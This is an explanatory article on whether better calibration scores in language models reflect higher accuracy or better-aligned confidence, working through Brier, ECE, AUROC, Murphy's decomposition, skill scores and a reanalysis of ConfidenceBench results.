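# Do better calibration scores in language models come from accuracy or from better-aligned confidence?

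## What does a calibration score measure, and why can it improve in two ways?

A language model can attach a probability to each answer it gives, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% to each of a hundred answers, about eighty are right. People use these probabilities to decide which answers to double-check, and software agents use them to decide whether to act or to stop and ask. Researchers therefore score models on calibration, and larger models often score better than smaller ones. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) took their results to suggest that calibration improves mainly because models get more answers right, not because they have "well-aligned confidences".

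If they are right, a model with a better calibration score may just have fewer wrong answers than its predecessor, without being any better at signalling which ones are wrong. The suspicion could be false, because accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) described networks whose calibration got worse while their error rate fell. To test the suspicion, we need to know what goes into the scores.

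### Where the confidence comes from

Every calibration score uses two numbers per answer. The confidence c is a probability from 0 to 1 that the model's answer is correct. The correctness y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy a is the average of y over all the questions.

Whether an answer counts as correct depends on the grader. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) corrected earlier results because an automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly where the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Regrading raised the four models' measured accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points, while their confidence stayed the same.

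Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. The most direct is to ask the model to state it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a model the question and its own full response, ask for a number from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. Some studies use verbal hedges such as "possibly" instead. Stated numbers tend to be coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round values.

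Token probabilities give a finer signal. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. In a variant called P(True), they show the model its answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of the token "A".

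The remaining method measures how often repeated answers agree. Yang and colleagues ask each question ten times and use the share of runs that match the first one as the confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) compares samples with the most frequent answer instead, so if six of ten samples give that answer, the confidence is 0.6. Some researchers also estimate confidence from a model's internal states, which *Confidence over Time* (2026) lists as a separate family of methods.

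These methods do not all measure the same thing. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that the internal representations behind a stated confidence carry substantial information that the token probabilities lack. Even a single method can give very different numbers depending on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and changed only the preceding text when measuring each answer's token probability. Average confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token scores were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. A calibration score therefore depends on both the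 model and how its confidence is measured, so comparing two models makes sense only if their confidence is measured the same way.

### Three scores on six answers

Three scores do most of the work in this literature. Here they are on six invented answers, few enough to score by hand.

| Answer | Confidence c | Correctness y | (c − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
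| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is 4/6, or 0.667, and average confidence is 0.683.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness over N answers:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

The last column adds up to 1.19, so the score is 1.19/6 = 0.198, where lower is better. More than two thirds of the total comes from answer 3, the one confident mistake.

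**Expected calibration error** (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers n in it:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

With ten bins of equal width, the three answers at 0.9 share a bin. Two of the three are right, which leaves a gap of 0.233. Both answers at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.4, and the answer at 0.2 is wrong, a gap of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.283.

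That figure depends heavily on the bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.6 fall into the same bin and nearly cancel, so ECE drops to 0.05. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. Kissling and colleagues use adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE that puts an equal number of answers in each bin.

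**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), interpreted it for medical diagnosis as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For language models the pair is a correct answer and a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one of each at random, bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. Ties earn half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies:

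AUROC = P(c of correct answer > c of wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The six answers make eight such pairs. Answer 6 has lower confidence than all four correct answers, which earns 4 points. Answer 3 ties with two correct answers, which earns 1 point, and has higher confidence than the other two, which earns none. AUROC is therefore 5/8 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

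### What makes a scoring rule proper

The Brier score began in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", which meant reporting something other than what they believed in order to score better. (Brier's original formula sums over every possible outcome, so for rain or no rain it gives twice the modern value.) Statisticians now call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use *strictly proper* only for rules under which every other report has a worse expected score.

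A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence c. With probability p the squared error is (1 − c)², and otherwise it is c². The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p, so a model gets its best expected score only by honestly reporting p as its confidence. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the answer, so the choice of c doesn't affect it.

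Squaring the difference between c and y prevents a model from improving its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If the score were the plain distance between them, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 if it reported 0.7, and a better score of 0.30 if it reported 1.

ECE is not strictly proper either, so it can be gamed. Replacing the confidence of each of the six answers with 0.667, the overall accuracy, puts them all in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and ECE falls from 0.283 to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give this weakness as the reason to prefer the Brier score, which worsens from 0.198 to 0.222 under the same change. AUROC drops to 0.5 because every answer now has the same confidence.

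### Level and separation

That trick works because "well-aligned confidence" covers two properties. *Level* is whether a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct, which is calibration in the narrow sense. *Separation*, also called discrimination, is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. ECE measures level and AUROC measures separation, while the Brier score depends on both.

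Cacioli illustrates the difference with two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and it reports 95% confidence when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong. Model A's confidence level matches its accuracy exactly, so its ECE is zero. Model B's average confidence is 88%, eight points above its accuracy, and its ECE is 0.16 if it reports exactly 95% or 60% for every answer.

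Yet a user can act only on Model B's confidence, because every answer it marks 60% is wrong, while Model A gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Model B therefore has a perfect AUROC of 1, compared with 0.5 for Model A. It also has the better Brier score (0.074 against 0.090, where lower is better), although it makes twice as many mistakes. Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Someone who had seen its record could relabel 95% as "right" and 60% as "wrong", but relabelling Model A's single confidence value could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Real models never separate their answers this cleanly, but the asymmetry holds in milder cases too.

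Brier knew that it was not enough for the average forecast to match how often it rains. In a table of ten real forecasts, it had rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have matched that rate exactly and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, had a better score of 0.19.

### When confidence stays fixed and the score improves

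So far accuracy has stayed in the background. Yang and colleagues bring it forward with the simplest possible case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. All its answers fall into one bin, so

ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, a share a of the answers has squared error (1 − q)² and the rest have q², which gives

Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Whenever q is above 0.5, the factor (1 − 2q) is negative, and the Brier score falls in a straight line as accuracy rises.

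A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has an ECE of 0.4 and a Brier score of 0.81 − 0.40 = 0.41. If more knowledge raises its accuracy to 80% and it still assigns 90% to every answer, its ECE falls to 0.1 and its Brier score to 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. Both of these usual calibration scores improve a great deal, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

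The original model could also have improved by keeping its accuracy at 50% and lowering its stated confidence to match. ECE would then have fallen to zero and the Brier score to 0.25. Someone who saw only the two scores before and after could not tell whether the model had become more accurate or had only lowered its confidence.

Some real models behave much like this example. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of answers, whether or not they are right. For models like these, higher accuracy almost guarantees a better calibration score. This effect depends on overconfidence. If a model always reported 30% confidence, its Brier score would get worse as its accuracy rose, and its ECE would also get worse once accuracy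 passed 30%.

The more accurate model is better calibrated. Level is a relation between confidence and accuracy, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so a user who takes "90%" at face value is misled less than before. The scores are therefore not simply wrong. The dispute is over what caused the improvement, which matters for predicting how well calibrated the model will be on other questions. If the same model is given a harder set and is again right half the time, the full 40-point gap returns.

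Gneiting and Raftery note that scores for competing weather forecasters are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Two language models that answer the same benchmark do not quite meet this condition, because each model is forecasting whether its own answers are correct. That is much easier to forecast for a model that is right 95% of the time than for one that is right half the time.

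## How does the Brier score divide into accuracy and alignment?

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published an identity that splits the Brier score into three terms. The first measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the event happens when each is given. The second, which is subtracted, measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. The third measures how hard the events are to forecast, and depends only on how often the event happens overall. When the event is a model answering correctly, that overall frequency is the model's accuracy.

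### Deriving Murphy's identity

Sort the answers into groups that share a confidence value. Group k contains n_k of the N answers, all with confidence c_k, and a share a_k of them is correct. The algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper works for a group too, with a_k in place of p:

average squared error in group k = (c_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k)

Here (c_k − a_k)² is the squared gap between the group's confidence and its accuracy, and a_k(1 − a_k) is the Brier score the group would still have if its confidence equaled its accuracy.

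That remainder splits again. Correctness over all the answers has variance a(1 − a). Like any variance, it equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them:

a(1 − a) = Σ (n_k/N) a_k(1 − a_k) + Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)²

Averaging the group errors and substituting gives Murphy's identity:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Murphy called the three terms, in order, *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. The name "reliability" is confusing because the term is a penalty, and its best value is zero.

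Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.7, and 35 are right. Accuracy is 0.8. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so reliability is 0. Each group's accuracy is 0.1 away from the average, so resolution is 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and

Brier = 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15

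Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term is also a difference between Brier scores, which makes the terms easier to interpret. Uncertainty is the Brier score the model would get if it reported its average accuracy, here 80%, as its confidence in every answer. Resolution is the improvement over that score from replacing each confidence value with the accuracy of the answers in its group. Reliability is how much worse the Brier score is with the model's actual confidence values than with those replacements. If the same model had reported 1.0 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, its ten points of overconfidence would have made reliability 0.01, cancelling the gain from resolution and bringing the Brier score to 0.16.

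Resolution is similar to separation, but it ignores whether the correct answers have the higher confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives an extreme case in which every correct answer has confidence 0 and every incorrect answer has confidence 1. Resolution is then at its maximum, because the two groups differ completely in accuracy, but AUROC is 0. The reliability term is at its maximum of 1 and accounts for the whole Brier score.

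### Uncertainty changes with the model

In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term cancels out when methods are compared on the same days. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) compared four methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger, over the same summer. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.206 to 0.266, but uncertainty was 0.244 for all four because they forecast the same days. The differences in score therefore came entirely from reliability and resolution. The paper describes uncertainty as the difficulty of the problem, independent of the forecast.

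This assumption fails for language models that judge their own answers, because each model has its own accuracy and so its own a(1 − a). A model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has no separation, but its Brier score is 0.16 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.0475 if it is right 95% of the time.

The effect reverses below 50% accuracy, because a(1 − a) peaks at a = 0.5. If a model improves from 20% to 50% correct and reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. A model that answered every question wrong and reported 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0.

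Uncertainty depends only on accuracy, but reliability and resolution depend on both accuracy and confidence, so they don't measure alignment alone. When the earlier model that always reports 90% went from 50% to 80% accuracy, uncertainty fell by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, and reliability fell by 0.15, from 0.16 to 0.01. Most of the improvement in its Brier score came from reliability, although the model's confidence never changed. Accuracy also limits resolution, which can't exceed a(1 − a). For a model that is 95% accurate, the limit is 0.0475.

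*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a real model. Qwen3-14B answered two sets of factual questions and was right 72.9% of the time on TriviaQA and 26.7% of the time on EntityQuestions. The Brier score of its stated confidence was 0.184 on TriviaQA and 0.455 on EntityQuestions. The gap arises mostly because the model stayed confident while its accuracy fell, which raised ECE from 0.178 to 0.529. Almost none of the gap comes from the uncertainty term, which is 0.198 on TriviaQA and 0.196 on EntityQuestions because the two accuracies are almost equally far from 50%. (These uncertainty values use accuracy over all answers, although 2% of the TriviaQA answers and 10% of the EntityQuestions answers had no usable confidence.)

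The identity gives a clean comparison when the answers stay the same and only the source of confidence changes. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models that were right 28% of the time. The uncertainty term was therefore 0.202 for all three.

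| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. After calibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy, so its calibration error was low but it did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Agreement between samples had twice the resolution, which gave it a better Brier score despite its larger calibration error.

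Switching to another scoring rule does not remove the dependence on accuracy. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends Murphy's identity to all strictly proper scores. The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the log score's terms, in which Kullback–Leibler divergences (measures of how far one probability distribution is from another) replace the squared distances, and the entropy −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a) replaces a(1 − a). With natural logarithms, the 100 answers score 0 − 0.032 + 0.500 = 0.468. Entropy also peaks at a = 0.5, so the log score has the same reversal. The log score also becomes infinite if a model is ever wrong at 100% confidence.

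### The Brier skill score

A common adjustment is to compare each model with its own baseline. The *Brier skill score* divides the Brier score by uncertainty and subtracts the result from 1:

skill = 1 − Brier / [a(1 − a)] = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect model has a skill of 1. A model that always reports its average accuracy has a skill of 0, and a model with negative skill would have scored better by doing the same. The model with 100 answers has a skill of 0.06 because its two groups barely differ in accuracy. In Cacioli's hypothetical example, Model A always reports 90% confidence and has a skill of 0, while Model B is less accurate but has a skill of 0.54.

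The skill score becomes unstable as accuracy approaches 1, because its denominator approaches zero. If a model always reports a confidence four percentage points below its accuracy, its skill score is −0.01 at 80% accuracy but −0.16 at 99%.

When a model makes few mistakes, a single answer can also change its skill score a great deal. If a model gets 198 of 200 questions right and gives every answer 99% confidence, its skill score is 0. Lowering its confidence to 50% on one of the two wrong answers raises the score to 0.37. If a model makes no mistakes, its skill score is undefined.

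### ConfidenceBench with each model's accuracy taken into account

The skill score changes how the results of one recent benchmark can be interpreted. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026. The benchmark has 200 private multiple-choice questions, fifty in each of four categories: spatial puzzles, multi-step arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time choosing one of four options and giving a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer answered the set once, with internet access and one minute per question.

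The table below adds a(1 − a) and skill to the published accuracy and Brier scores. The calculation treats the average over three runs as if it came from one set of answers. "Not refused" is the number of responses with a usable choice, out of 600 for a model and 200 for the human.

| Model | Not refused | Accuracy | Brier | a(1 − a) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
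| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 600 | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human | 200 | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 577 | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 587 | 0.758 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 527 | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 488 | 0.705 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 581 | 0.749 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
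| Claude Opus 4.5 | 600 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 600 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 600 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 591 | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 561 | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 600 | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

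Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score owes more to accuracy and Claude's owes more to confidence that varies with correctness. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence every time, and its actual confidence lowered that by 0.040. For Claude, the same baseline was 0.182, and its actual confidence lowered it by 0.079.

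ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, and conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak support for that conclusion. The two models differ only beyond the third decimal place, while their scores varied from run to run with standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012. Other figures support it better. Claude has the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086), and on a smoothed version of ECE its lead is wider (0.059 against 0.115).

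The gap in skill is also uncertain. If the run-to-run errors in accuracy and Brier score are independent, a single run's skill varies by about 0.04 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. Repeated runs on the same questions can't measure how much the results depend on which questions the benchmark contains. For an accuracy of 0.76 on 200 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 0.03 to accuracy alone.

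The human has the highest skill, although two models have slightly better Brier scores. The human result comes from one person's single attempt, and the published accuracies by category average 66%, not the reported 70.5%. At 66%, the human's skill would be 0.53.

Dividing by each model's own uncertainty also changes which models look poor. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence. Five models do worse. But 0.1875 is the uncertainty of a model that is right a quarter of the time, and none of these models has that accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 0.191, which is worse than 0.1875 but better than its own baseline of 0.220. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does worse than either baseline. Its ECE is 0.344, and because an average of squares is never below the square of the average, its reliability term must be at least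 0.344 squared, or about 0.118. That is almost all of the gap between its Brier score and its uncertainty.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that the larger model in each generation has the better Brier score, and they take this as evidence that scale improves calibration. With skill in place of the Brier score, the pattern holds for Claude Opus over Claude Sonnet and for Gemini 3.1 Pro over Flash-Lite. It disappears for Gemini 2.5, where Pro has a skill of 0.00 and Flash 0.05. It also disappears for GPT-5, where Standard, Mini and Nano have 0.35, 0.35 and 0.36. In these families the larger model's better Brier score reflects its accuracy.

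The GPT-5 result depends on how refusals are counted in the table. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable choice in 112 of its 600 responses, many of them refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. According to the methods section, the researchers scored each refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse hard questions look better. But the table's response count for each model excludes refusals, so its averages may exclude them too.

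Whether the published averages include refusals matters because a refusal scored as a random choice at 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and easy to tell apart from the other answers, so it adds to resolution. If the averages include refusals scored this way, removing them gives GPT-5 Standard a skill of 0.32, Mini 0.27 and Nano 0.22, so the larger models again score higher. If the averages already exclude refusals, the three models are level in skill, but each has answered a somewhat different set of questions.

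Comparing GPT-5 Low with GPT-5 Standard avoids most of this problem, because they are the same base model with different amounts of reasoning and they refused about equally often. Standard is less than two points more accurate, but its skill is 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Low. More reasoning seems to have improved the confidence estimates themselves, although Low's Brier score varied a good deal between runs.

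### Estimating the terms from real answers

The skill score depends only on accuracy and the Brier score, so grouping the answers differently does not change it. Nor does it change resolution minus reliability, which always equals a(1 − a) minus the Brier score. But calculating resolution and reliability separately requires grouping the answers, and the results depend on how researchers choose the groups.

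Murphy's identity is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence. This suits stated confidence, which tends to fall on a few round numbers. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so researchers put them into bins, and the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, traced the difference to two missing terms: the variance of the forecasts inside each bin, and their covariance with the outcomes. For 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, the usual three terms exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. In the ten-bin figures of Ghosh and colleagues, the difference is at most about 0.001.

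Statisticians disagree about which component the leftover belongs to. Stephenson and colleagues add it to resolution because simple relabelling cannot easily remove it. It becomes part of reliability in Siegert's version, which is calculated from differences between scores.

Even without a leftover, the choice of bins can change the shape of a calibration chart. Dimitriadis and colleagues charted one of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different shapes. They use a method called isotonic regression to form the groups from the data instead. It sorts the answers by confidence and finds the accuracy at each value. Wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring groups, until accuracy never falls. The resulting terms are never negative and always add up to the Brier score. If accuracy already rises with confidence, they equal Murphy's terms.

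The six answers from the previous section show how much these versions can differ. Accuracy falls from 100% at confidence 0.6 to 67% at 0.9, so isotonic regression merges those two groups into one with an accuracy of 80%. Splitting the answers into two bins at 0.5 happens to give the same grouping.

| Method | Reliability | Resolution | Sum with uncertainty (0.222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group per confidence value | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.198 |
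| Two bins, leftover ignored | 0.007 | 0.089 | 0.140 |
| Two bins, leftover in resolution (Stephenson and colleagues) | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| Two bins, leftover in reliability (Siegert) | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.198 |
| Isotonic regression (Dimitriadis and colleagues) | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.198 |

Murphy's original version gives a higher resolution than isotonic regression because it counts the difference in accuracy between the 0.6 and 0.9 groups, even though the 0.9 group is the less accurate one. Isotonic regression doesn't count this difference. When confidence is completely reversed, isotonic regression merges all the answers into one group and resolution drops to zero.

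Small samples cause a separate problem. If every answer has a different confidence value, each group contains one answer, and its accuracy is 0 or 1. Replacing each confidence value with its group's accuracy then gives perfect forecasts. Resolution reaches its maximum and reliability equals the whole Brier score, regardless of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2011) describes a milder, common form of this error, in which the observed terms give too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

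Chance alone also makes a perfectly calibrated model look slightly miscalibrated, because a group with a true accuracy of 90% will rarely be right exactly 90% of the time. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while resolution can err either way. They proved that no unbiased split exists and proposed one with smaller biases. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the corrections:

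- subtract (1/N) Σ a_k(1 − a_k) n_k/(n_k − 1) from both reliability and resolution;
- add a(1 − a)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty.

For the model with 100 answers, the correction changes reliability from 0 to −0.003, resolution from 0.010 to 0.009, and uncertainty from 0.160 to 0.162, leaving the Brier score at 0.15. True reliability cannot be negative, but the estimate falls below zero because accuracy in the two groups matches confidence more exactly than chance would normally allow. In simulations with 250 forecasts each, the correction cut the average bias in resolution from 0.0032 to 0.0003.

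These biases are small compared with a Brier score, but not compared with a good model's reliability term. With 200 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated model whose group accuracies are typically near 80% would show a reliability term of about 0.008 by chance. That is four times the value Ghosh and colleagues measured for stated confidence on a larger sample.

### Differences that grouping by confidence hides

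All of these methods treat answers with the same confidence as alike, but some of those answers may be much more likely to be right than others. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group in which 60% of people have cancer. The 60% is correct for the group as a whole, but everyone in one part of the group might have cancer, and only 20% in another. The *grouping loss* is the part of the Brier score that comes from ignoring such differences.

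In the 100-answer example, suppose that 25 of the 50 answers at 0.7 are about famous people and are all right, while the other 25 are about obscure people and only 10 are right. The group is still right 70% of the time, so Murphy's terms do not change. But a model that reported 100% for the famous people and 40% for the obscure ones would have a Brier score of 0.105 instead of 0.15. The difference of 0.045 is the grouping loss. Relabelling cannot remove this loss, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain, because answers with the same confidence all get the same new label. Removing it requires confidence that draws on more information.

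In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was also satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The overall average hid errors that would matter to anyone asking about those groups.

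The full grouping loss can't be measured because nobody knows the true probability that each answer is correct. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound by dividing the answers into subgroups by their features and comparing accuracy between subgroups at the same confidence. The estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within subgroups. When the resolution term is low, therefore, the model may be missing a distinction it could have made, or the outcomes may be unpredictable.

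For language models, some of that unpredictability comes from random sampling, since a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected Brier score on single answers equals the squared error in predicting the model's success rate on each question, plus the variance of correctness between attempts. If a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts, a confidence of exactly 70% still has an expected score of 0.21.

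## How much of a gap between two models is due to accuracy?

Murphy's identity sorts answers by confidence and looks at how many in each group are correct. Sorting them into correct and wrong answers, and looking at the confidence in each group, gives a different split of the same score. Call the mean squared error on correct answers B1 and the mean squared error on wrong answers B0. B1 averages (1 − c)², so it is low when a model is confident in its right answers. B0 averages c², so it is low when the model doubts its wrong ones. If a share a of the answers is correct,

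Brier = a·B1 + (1 − a)·B0

Of the 80 correct answers in the calibrated 100-answer example, 45 have confidence 0.9 and 35 have 0.7, so B1 is 0.045. Of the 20 wrong answers, 5 have confidence 0.9 and 15 have 0.7, so B0 is 0.57. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.15, as before, and the 20 wrong answers contribute about three quarters of it.

Yang and colleagues use this split to generalise their constant-confidence case. If B1 and B0 stay fixed, the Brier score changes linearly with accuracy, and it improves as accuracy rises whenever B1 is lower than B0. They expect most models to meet this condition, because models tend to be confident in their right answers and too confident in their wrong ones. In the 100-answer example, each extra percentage point of accuracy would improve the score by about 0.005, even if the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers stayed the same.

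### Kitagawa's method for comparing rates

Demographers face a similar problem with death rates. A town of pensioners can have a higher death rate than a town of students even if people of the same age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a gap into a part due to differences in composition (here, age) and a part due to differences in the rates within each age group. She weighted each part by the average of the two populations. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts that the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of her work, each published a regression method for wage gaps in 1973, and that her method is a special case of theirs.

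For language models, the "age groups" are correct and wrong answers. Accuracy is the composition, and B1 and B0 are the rates. If model A has a lower Brier score than model B, its gain over B is

gain = (a_A − a_B) × (mean B0 − mean B1) + ā(B1_B − B1_A) + (1 − ā)(B0_B − B0_A)

The means are over the two models, and ā is their average accuracy. The first product is the *accuracy effect*, the part of the gain that comes from more correct answers. The rest is the *confidence effect*, which comes from how confident each model is when right and when wrong.

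### The result depends on the order of the steps

Kitagawa's averages conceal a choice. Take two invented models (not Cacioli's pair). Model A always says 80% and is right 80% of the time, so its Brier score is 0.16. Model B always says 50% and is right 50% of the time, so its score is 0.25. Combining each model's confidence with each accuracy gives four scores:

| | A's confidence (always 80%) | B's confidence (always 50%) |
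|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 50% correct | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Moving from B to A means changing both confidence and accuracy. If confidence changes first, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.34, a loss of 0.09, and the higher accuracy then improves it to 0.16, a gain of 0.18. If accuracy changes first, the score stays at 0.25, because a model whose confidence is always 50% has the same squared error whether it is right or wrong. The change in confidence then improves the score to 0.16, a gain of 0.09. Averaging the two orders, as Kitagawa's formula does, gives a confidence effect of zero and an accuracy effect of 0.09.

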